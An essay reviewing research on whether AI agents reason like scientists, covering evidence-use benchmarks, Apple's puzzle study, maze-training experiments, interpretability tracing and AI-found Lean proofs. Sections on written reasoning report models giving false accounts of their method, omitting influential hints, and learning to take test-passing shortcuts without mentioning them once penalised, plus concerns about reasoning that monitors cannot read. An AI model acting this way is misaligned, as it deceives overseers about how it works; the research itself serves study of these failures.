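The three models are now well behind the best available. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a set of tasks from researchers' own work, GPT-6 Astra completes 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%, but these scores don't show how the agents reached their answers. Other studies have examined how newer models handle evidence, but their tasks and measures differ from those in the Ríos-García study, so we can't use their figures to tell how much models have improved since then.

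Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, turned 119 existing runs into similar graphs, but measured the share of ideas contradicted by evidence that the agent went on to repair or explain. Simply dropping an idea with "that did not work" didn't count. On tasks that involved training a small language model, the average ranged from 43% for GPT-5.6 to 67% for GLM-5.2, though some models had very few runs with enough cases to score. This is a fairer measure than the share of all runs with a revision, and the results suggest that newer agents deal properly with contradictions roughly half the time.

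The agents were much worse at judging their own successes. When they tried to speed up the training of a language model, only 16% of the improvements they claimed were real, and in a chip design task only 29% were. In the first task, running the same program twice often changed the result by more than the agent's modification did, so many apparent improvements were due to chance. The agents started 60% of their follow-up experiments from an improvement that wasn't real.

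Shi and colleagues also found that more successful runs tended to explore more. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which an agent stopped looking for new approaches with most of its time left. Better models might both explore more and score higher, but when the same model attempted a task twice, the higher-scoring attempt had tried more new ideas late in the run in 11 of 16 pairs. Chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about one time in ten, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

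Another way to test whether an agent relies on evidence is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) did this with models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, the agents often noticed but answered as before, and the Claude agents still received 77% of the credit. Even when the researchers reversed the evidence, the answer often stayed the same. The agents may have recalled the answers or worked them out from background knowledge, so their high scores were poor evidence that they had learned anything from the data.

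In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents usually came across the evidence that would have distinguished between rival explanations but often failed to act on it.

But newer models don't always disregard data. In *NIBench* (2026), a test of conclusions about brain scans, access to the data raised accuracy from 40.7% to 73.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 59.3% to 73.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. The agents' remaining mistakes came from weighing the evidence badly after calculating the right numbers. Claude reached a firm conclusion 18 times when the evidence didn't settle the matter, and withheld one 11 times when the evidence supported it.

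*Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) also reports mixed results, from an experiment in which agents tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model and 4 of 8 with two others, the agent got a result that looked right, but its reasoning failed when conditions changed. Yet when five agents started with partly false information, all five rejected the false part because of the evidence. The failures show how flawed reasoning can lead to flawed results, because an agent that has the wrong mechanism will eventually meet a case where it gives the wrong answer.

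Models also seem to revise their beliefs quite consistently when that is all they have to do. A consistent reasoner should end up with the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how much a model's belief depended on which piece of evidence came first. For a claim otherwise at 50%, this effect would move GPT-5.6 Sol to about 51.5% and Claude Opus 5 to about 53%. This suggests that much of the trouble in long investigations lies in using what the model has learned to decide what to do next, though consistency doesn't guarantee that the model's beliefs are right.

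### Do human scientists follow the norms?

N.M. Anoop Krishnan, a co-author of the Ríos-García study, told Science News that human scientists work by an "iterative process" of forming hypotheses, testing them and changing their minds, and that AI does not. But the study has no human baseline, because no chemist attempted the tasks or had their work turned into a graph to count the unused results. Ai2's *evaluating scientific discovery agents* describes a benchmark that includes human scientists, but it compares how many problems humans and agents solve, not how they reason.

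A fair comparison would be difficult because people leave much poorer records. Shi and colleagues point out that a paper usually shows only the approach that worked, and that even a careful laboratory notebook leaves out much of the reasoning.

People don't always reason the way science ideally requires. In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six got it right at their first attempt, largely because the others tested sets that fitted their own idea, such as 8, 10, 12, instead of trying to disprove it. Working scientists also depart from the ideal. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s and found that researchers who got an unexpected result usually blamed the method first. In a 2012 survey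 of about 2,000 psychologists, more than a quarter admitted reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it.

Some of these departures are reasonable. Blaming the method is often correct, and the agent that blamed its simulation for the missing hydrogen atoms would have been reasonable to do so if it had then checked. People don't all start with a hypothesis either. In 1988 Dunbar and David Klahr described some who did and others who began by experimenting.

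Ríos-García and colleagues argue that human scientists also work within institutions that enforce the norms through peer review, replication and the risk of losing one's reputation. A stubborn researcher can do useful work if rivals are keen to prove them wrong. Individual scientists therefore don't need all the discipline that science requires, because the community supplies some of it. A group of undisciplined agents might likewise do good science if other agents, or people, reliably caught their mistakes.

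## Experiments on models' written reasoning

Ríos-García and colleagues judged how agents reason partly from what the agents wrote. This method works only if the written steps help produce the answers. Researchers have tested whether they do by altering models' written reasoning, training models on reasoning that makes no sense, and tracing the calculations inside the network.

### Apple's puzzles

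The best-known study of written reasoning is the one by Apple researchers that Marcus cited against language models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles because they could make a puzzle longer without changing its rules, and could check every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. The minimum number of moves is therefore

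M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In the other puzzles, models had to swap rows of checkers, rearrange stacks of blocks, or ferry pairs of people across a river under rules about who can be together.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that write long reasoning before they answer with versions of the same models that don't, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "thinking" turned on and off. On easy puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better and used less text. Long reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both versions failed completely on hard ones. With thinking on, Claude was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five discs and began to fail at about eight.

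As the puzzles approached the size at which a model collapsed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it usually had plenty of room to write more. When the models were given the algorithm and only had to carry out its steps, they still failed at about the same size. The number of moves did not reliably predict difficulty across puzzles. Claude could make about 100 moves in the ten-disc tower before its first mistake, but only about four in a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the training data may have included few of them.

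The collapse may come from a small weakness, because even a low, constant error rate would look like a sudden collapse as the puzzle gets longer. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 73% chance of finishing the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but an 8% chance with eight discs and a 0.003% chance with ten. A constant error rate wouldn't explain the river crossing results, though, or why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

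### What survived the reply

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus had written. Lawsen later said it had started as a joke, but it makes serious objections. He pointed out that Apple's river crossings with six or more pairs have no solution, because the boat holds only three people, yet models scored zero for not solving them. Models also sometimes stopped on purpose, as in someone else's repeat of the Hanoi test, where a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves 15 discs, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

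Output limits don't explain the collapse. At about ten tokens (fragments of text) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 discs, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine. He thinks they cut their answers short, but that doesn't explain an illegal move halfway through a list. The program is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could reproduce the solution from memory. Lawsen's objection doesn't account for the failure on three pairs, since that crossing has a solution, or for the failure to follow a supplied algorithm.

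Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in "Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking". The models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could work through the puzzle a few moves at a time. But they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions.

A scaffold can remove the limit on discs. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab reported that a system built on a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. The software asked for one move at a time, supplied only the current position and the strategy, and kept asking until one answer was a set number of votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and the wrong votes all agree, the chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is

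1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the chance of a wrong move at each step is about one in 96 million, which would give the system a 99% chance of getting every move right. The model was no better than before at writing out a long solution by itself.

An agent with a computer doesn't need the votes, because it can write and run the short program. So these puzzles no longer mark a limit on what AI systems can do, however many moves the newest models can list unaided. They test serial computation, since moving discs by a known rule doesn't require a hypothesis.

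### Training on the wrong reasoning

Writing out their reasoning helped models solve Apple's medium-difficulty puzzles, but that doesn't show that the meaning of the text was responsible. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether meaning matters in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). They trained small networks from scratch to solve mazes, so they knew everything the networks had learned from. Each maze was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and the answer was a list of moves from start to goal.

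The reasoning came from A* ("A-star"), a standard search algorithm. For each cell n that it reaches, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the number still to go, in this case the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell that is 12 steps from the start, and three columns and four rows from the goal, has f = 12 + 7 = 19. The algorithm always continues from the cell with the lowest f. In the training data, a record of every cell the algorithm opened and closed came before the correct route.

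The team trained some networks on 500,000 mazes with the correct search records. For others, it shuffled the records, so that each maze came with its own correct route but the record of a search through a different maze. These networks learned to write records that looked like A* searches but had nothing to do with the maze they were solving. The table shows how many mazes each network solved.

| Trained on | Tested on | No records | Correct records | Swapped records |
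|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | The same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | The same kind | not given | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Cave-like mazes | not given | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Swapped records weren't always better. On mazes with long corridors, for example, one network trained on swapped records solved 52.6%, while its counterpart trained on correct records solved 54.0%. But networks trained on either kind of record did far better than those trained without any.

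The team then trained the networks further, rewarding them only for correct routes, which is roughly how developers train large reasoning models. The network that had learned from correct records on randomly placed walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1%. Over the same period, the share of its correct answers that came with a flawless record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that an irrelevant record helps because the extra text works like a better prompt, bringing the problem closer to the network's training data. The extra text may also let the network do more computation before it answers, whatever the text means. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that transformers can learn to solve some problems by writing only rows of dots before the answer.

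As the team swapped a larger share of the records, accuracy fell at first and then recovered. Perhaps a network can learn to ignore records that are always irrelevant, but makes more mistakes when records are useful only some of the time.

The experiment shows that a network can learn this task without meaningful steps, but not that the networks with correct records made no use of them. Valmeekam and colleagues count a record as invalid if it contains a single mistake, so an invalid record may still contain useful reasoning. On the longest mazes they tested, only 51.8% of the correct answers had a flawless record. But a record for one of these mazes lists about 850 operations, and a network that made one random error in every 1,300 operations would get about the same result.

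A related test on an open grid, with no maze, gives stronger evidence that the networks hadn't learned A*. A* would head straight for the goal. A network trained on mazes without loops solved only 5 of 100 of these problems, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. It had learned to write text that looked like A*, but not to apply the algorithm to unfamiliar problems, which is one of the things human-style reasoning requires.

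It is less clear how far this applies to large models. The networks had about 380 million parameters (weights) and were trained only on mazes. A large model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which the steps usually do lead to the conclusion, so it would benefit much more from using what the steps mean. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results for Qwen3 8B, a general language model about 20 times the size of their networks, but that is still a small model. They claim only that written reasoning needn't be meaningful, not that it can never be.

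In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a large model's reasoning with rows of dots. The model did no better than when it answered immediately, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. Newer models may be starting to benefit from filler text. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that models such as Claude Opus 4.5 do slightly better at mathematics when filler comes before the answer.

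### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces some of its answers. They built a stand-in for parts of the network from components that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number near 60, and followed which components activated which others. Then they suppressed or strengthened the corresponding activity in the real model to check that this had the predicted effect.

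When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was about 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the team asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

This is a clear case of a model giving a false account of its own method, but the account came after the answer and so couldn't have helped produce it. People also give false accounts of how they made a choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12%. The shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position had influenced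 them.

In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude wrote its reasoning before its answer. The team asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and mentioned that the user had got 4. Claude couldn't calculate the cosine. Tracing showed that it worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine value that would give 4, then wrote that value down as if it had calculated it. When the problem had a square root that Claude could calculate, its internal steps matched its written ones. So the same model can write reasoning that produces its answer or reasoning that only justifies it. Tracing can't show how often each happens, because it takes a lot of work and gave the team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

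### What the text leaves out

To measure how often models leave out what influenced them, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model gave a different answer without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it, the hint had very probably caused the change. The researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint in these cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions.

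The rate can also change during training. A model may learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

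If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1), while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth (1.26 × 63.6 / 88.8 = 0.9). In that case, much of the 61% fall came from the model writing less about shortcuts rather than leaving them out entirely. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't act on the written reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

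Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

These results show that written reasoning is an unreliable record of why a model did something. They also show that a model doesn't need to write about a shortcut to take it. But noticing a professor's opinion, or remembering a trick that worked before, takes very little calculation. A model may find it much harder to leave out written steps that it needs to reach the answer.

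### When the steps matter

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested which steps in a solution a model relies on. They took solutions that a model had got right, changed one step (a 2 into a 7, for example), deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. If the final answer was still right, the model must have ignored or corrected the false step, and if it was wrong, the model probably relied on that step. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024.

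| Type of question | Correct answers before any interference | Wrong answers after a false step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Gemma could usually solve the school mathematics problems without its written steps, so a false step rarely affected its answer. It relied on the steps much more when the questions were hard for it. This is roughly what the theorems about intermediate steps predict, since a single pass through the network can do only a limited amount of computation.

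The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the school mathematics but used false statements in the other questions. So they ran two more tests. False statements in the school mathematics led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the type of change.

However, a model that follows a false step may be copying a claim instead of reasoning. Some of the false steps confidently asserted a wrong answer, and a model that lacks the relevant fact may simply repeat that answer. In a category called "global facts", where there is little to work out, 53.7% of the answers went wrong. The harder arithmetic is better evidence, because a changed number there spoils the answer only if the model uses it in the next calculation. Two people who checked the labels also thought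 the model had not followed the false step in 40% of one sample of apparent failures on hard reasoning. Even if that share applied to all the apparent failures, the failure rate would still be about 25%, six times the rate for school mathematics.

Evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. In "When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors" (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the experiments with hints, but made some hints so complicated that a model had to do a calculation to use them. The models then wrote out the calculation, which revealed the hint. A model can easily fail to mention a remark that influenced its answer, but it is much less able to hide a long calculation that it can't do without writing out the steps.

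### Serial steps without text

The amount that a model can do in its head depends on how engineers build it. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes anything. This improved the model's performance but means that it reveals less of its "thinking". Ammon News' *OpenAI's new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts* (2026) adds that Astra reportedly makes only limited use of the technique, and quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, who was extremely concerned but didn't know whether Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist said that the company was committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable, according to Kahn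 (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

If developers take this further, a model could do long serial computations with little or no written reasoning. The maze experiments, the hints and Google's training run already show that a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its answer. None of them shows that a model can do without serial computation, and the false steps in hard arithmetic suggest that today's models still do part of that computation in their written reasoning. Apple's puzzles show that models are prone to errors in long serial computations without help from a program or a scaffold.

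These experiments provide much less evidence about whether models test and revise ideas as scientists do, because most of the tasks have a fixed method or a known answer. The most similar behaviour they measure is a model noticing a false step and correcting it. An LLM that labelled Jia and Mu's results counted such corrections in 27% of cases, but the two human checkers thought that in many of these the model had simply ignored the false step. In the same study, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which had reasoning training, followed false steps less often and seemed to correct them more often. This is modest evidence that training can teach a model to check what it has written, though correcting a wrong number in a sum is very different from giving up a favourite hypothesis.

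## Verified discoveries: what search and checking can replace

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. This matters less in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof regardless of how the model found it. Lean is the most popular language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small trusted program, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and the steps before it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs that settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

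### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is an outside force. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

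OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution in which the fluid's velocity becomes infinite while the force applied to it stays smooth. It is easy to write down a velocity that becomes infinite and use the equation to work out the force that would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too. In the announced solution, the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains.

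The company began training the model behind the proof on August 28. On September 1, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, its staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff assigned some groups to prove that fluids never blow up and others to prove that they can.

About 100 agents first solved a related problem, showing in about 50 hours that solutions to the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up without any outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler proof, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, staff used Codex to collect the groups' most useful ideas and put them into new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started.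 GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

By this account, people chose the problem, divided the work and spread the best ideas, but left the mathematics to the agents. But the agents started from a strategy that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built blow-ups out of an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer is well behaved, but the total force they require isn't smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two of them the heroes of the story. So the AI found the missing step in a strategy that people had devised but had been unable to complete.

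Scientific American reports that a rival pair, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had spent about a year on the same approach with help from language models. They proved blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that each new layer of the cascade is a small, rapidly varying correction. The slower motion around it amplifies the correction until it takes over and the next layer can begin. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

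In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the approaches experts expected. It builds an approximate solution by computer, then proves that an exact one exists nearby.

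### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The zeta function is defined by a sum, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers where that sum no longer works. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. If true, the conjecture limits how irregular the primes can be. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula for estimating their number would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

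According to Anthropic, Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August 2026, but the attempt produced a new result about the zeros. On November 20, Alpöge released a full proof he had found with Claude.

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on a simpler relative of the problem, which involves counting points on a curve. The trick is to construct a polynomial that is zero at each of the points many times over, as (x − 3)⁵ is zero five times at x = 3. In the simplest case, a polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it vanishes M times at each of N points, then

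N ≤ D / M

Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among whole numbers, because finding them involves differentiating. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude handled this. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. Claude then worked out how to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. It suggested that a sum over primes up to X would need a chain of length √X. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

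Alpöge therefore guided the work, and Claude worked out much of the argument. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Torres also cites Quanta, which contrasted Alpöge's months of guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

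Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper, because the prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted it.

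Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof also passed every check.

### An exponent that experts didn't expect

The usual way to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers, or matrices, takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices takes about n^2.81 steps, because doubling n multiplies the work by about 7, which is roughly 2^2.81. Researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. It can't be less than 2, since the answer has n² entries, and many experts expected the true value to be 2.

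In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it published a proof that no method can do better. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, n³ is a trillion, n^2.25 is a billion and n² is a hundred million.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes both arguments. The faster method uses a theory of Strassen's. The proof that nothing beats it assumes that a better algorithm exists and uses that algorithm to repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate argument shows that these networks can't shrink below a certain size, so the better algorithm can't exist. Computer scientists often prove limits this way, by showing that a solution to one problem would give an impossible solution to another. But most of them expected a different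 conclusion, so the system can't have reached this one by repeating the experts' opinion.

### Many attempts and one good checker

Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 at some proof succeeds. The chance that n independent attempts include at least one success is

1 − 0.999^n

This is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 99.995% for 10,000. A typical batch of 10,000 contains 10 correct proofs and 9,990 failures, and something has to tell them apart. If a checker passes every correct answer but also a fraction f of the failures, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

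p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the success rate, in this case 1/1000.

| Failures that the checker passes | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 52% | 0.2% |

If 10 of 10,000 attempts are right, a checker that passes only 1% of failures lets through about 100 wrong answers along with the 10 right ones. More attempts don't improve this ratio, because the number of wrong answers grows as fast as the number of right ones. The last row uses the rate at which Sakana AI's Automated Reviewer accepted papers from 2025 that the conference had rejected. Anyone who ran The AI Scientist 10,000 times and trusted that reviewer could end up with thousands of bad papers.

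A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two independent checkers each accept 1% of wrong answers, together they would accept 0.01%, and 91% of the accepted answers would be right. This is one reason to run several independently written checkers on the Riemann proof. AI reviewers that have learned from similar text are more likely to make the same mistakes.

The attempts also have to differ. If 10,000 agents have the same blind spot, they all fail, so it makes sense to have different groups try different approaches.

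Repetition alone is not a practical way to produce a long proof. If a proof has 20 steps, and a model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each right, it would need about 10^20 attempts to get them all right at once. If it can check each step before going on to the next, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 200 altogether. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's original code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results that lead to the main one), and the kernel can check each of them.

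Checking can replace the discipline of noticing that an argument has failed, but it helps much less in deciding what to try next. Lean accepts a true but useless lemma as readily as the one the proof needs. A blind search through possible lemmas would be hopeless, so the models must have some way of choosing steps that usually leads in a useful direction.

### Why other research is harder to check

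Lean would have rejected the argument from the shadow evaluations that six failures prove an impossibility. It would also have caught the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three algebraic geometry papers in October, none of which had been formalised in Lean. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, criticises the same collection for serious errors and for failing to credit other people's ideas, though Lean can't detect missing credit.

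Checking also can't establish whether someone has formalised the right statement. The Lean version of the matrix theorem, for example, doesn't allow algorithms that divide, though the written version does. The difference hardly matters here, since Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. But in open-ended research, even a perfect calculation can be worthless if it measures the wrong thing.

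The speed of checking matters too. If checking an answer takes a minute, one computer can check 10,000 in a week. Mukunda (2026) notes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that AI has done best in fields with plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Cancer research depends on experiments on living things, which can take years, so nobody can run 10,000 of them to find the ten that work.

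### Unfamiliar reasoning, or none

The systems that produced these proofs may have relied on something like human-style reasoning, so the proofs don't clearly show that AGI can do without it. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, sent each other 2.7 million messages, and built on one another's intermediate results. Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof, at least as Alpöge describes it, was to carry an idea from a problem where it works to one where it seemed not to apply, which is how mathematicians often make progress.

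We can't tell from the finished proofs whether this was reasoning, because a proof leaves out the failed attempts. Lean code may not even contain the argument that a model wrote in words. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked Astra to put this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also departs from OpenAI's written proof in places. For one estimate, the written proof assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version assumes five. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean check doesn't show the written proof is right, though they don't say it is wrong.

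The agents' messages to each other would be better evidence. A researcher with access to them could label each step, as Ríos-García and colleagues did, and find out whether the agents dropped ideas because of what they learned or just tried so many that some worked. Models seem to depend on their written steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them, as these problems certainly were. I think the systems probably reasoned in some sense, but we don't yet know whether they reasoned the way scientists are supposed to.

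AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is a much clearer case of success without human-style reasoning. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that helps determine what it does. AlphaFold 2, which made the system famous in 2020, takes a protein's sequence, compares it with related sequences from other species, and outputs a position for each atom and a measure of confidence. It produces no argument or hypothesis. It feeds its first prediction back through the network to improve it, which is serial computation but doesn't resemble a scientist testing an idea.

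AlphaFold's developers could train it on known answers because laboratories had already measured more than 150,000 protein structures. Walker (2025) points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* that AlphaFold has predicted over 200 million structures without explaining the physics of folding or the route a protein takes as it folds. It also needs more data to handle proteins built from amino acids outside the 20 or so that life on Earth uses.

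AlphaFold shows that a machine can solve an important scientific problem without human-style reasoning, but AlphaFold can do little else. The systems that found the proofs are far more general, but it is much less clear that they lack such reasoning. Neither case is a good example of general AI working without human-style reasoning, because that would require a system that is both general and clearly unlike a human reasoner.

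### Closed problems and new ideas

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries, even ones beyond human ability, when the problem is closed, meaning that people have already agreed on the data and on what counts as an answer. He gives the example of BACON, a program from the 1980s credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, while Kepler had to decide which observations to trust. Collins thinks work like Kepler's requires belonging to a community that can invent language for problems nobody foresaw. He counts protein folding as a closed problem, part of what he calls "hypernormal" science.

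The mathematical results fit his description, since all three problems had exact statements before any AI worked on them. But solving a closed problem can still take new concepts. The proof about matrices uses tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. It introduces objects called "sphere tensors" and assigns tensors a "price" that behaves like a distance. Collins could reply that anyone can coin a term, and that it becomes part of a science only when other scientists find it useful. That is a fair test, but these terms are too new for us to know whether other scientists will find them useful.

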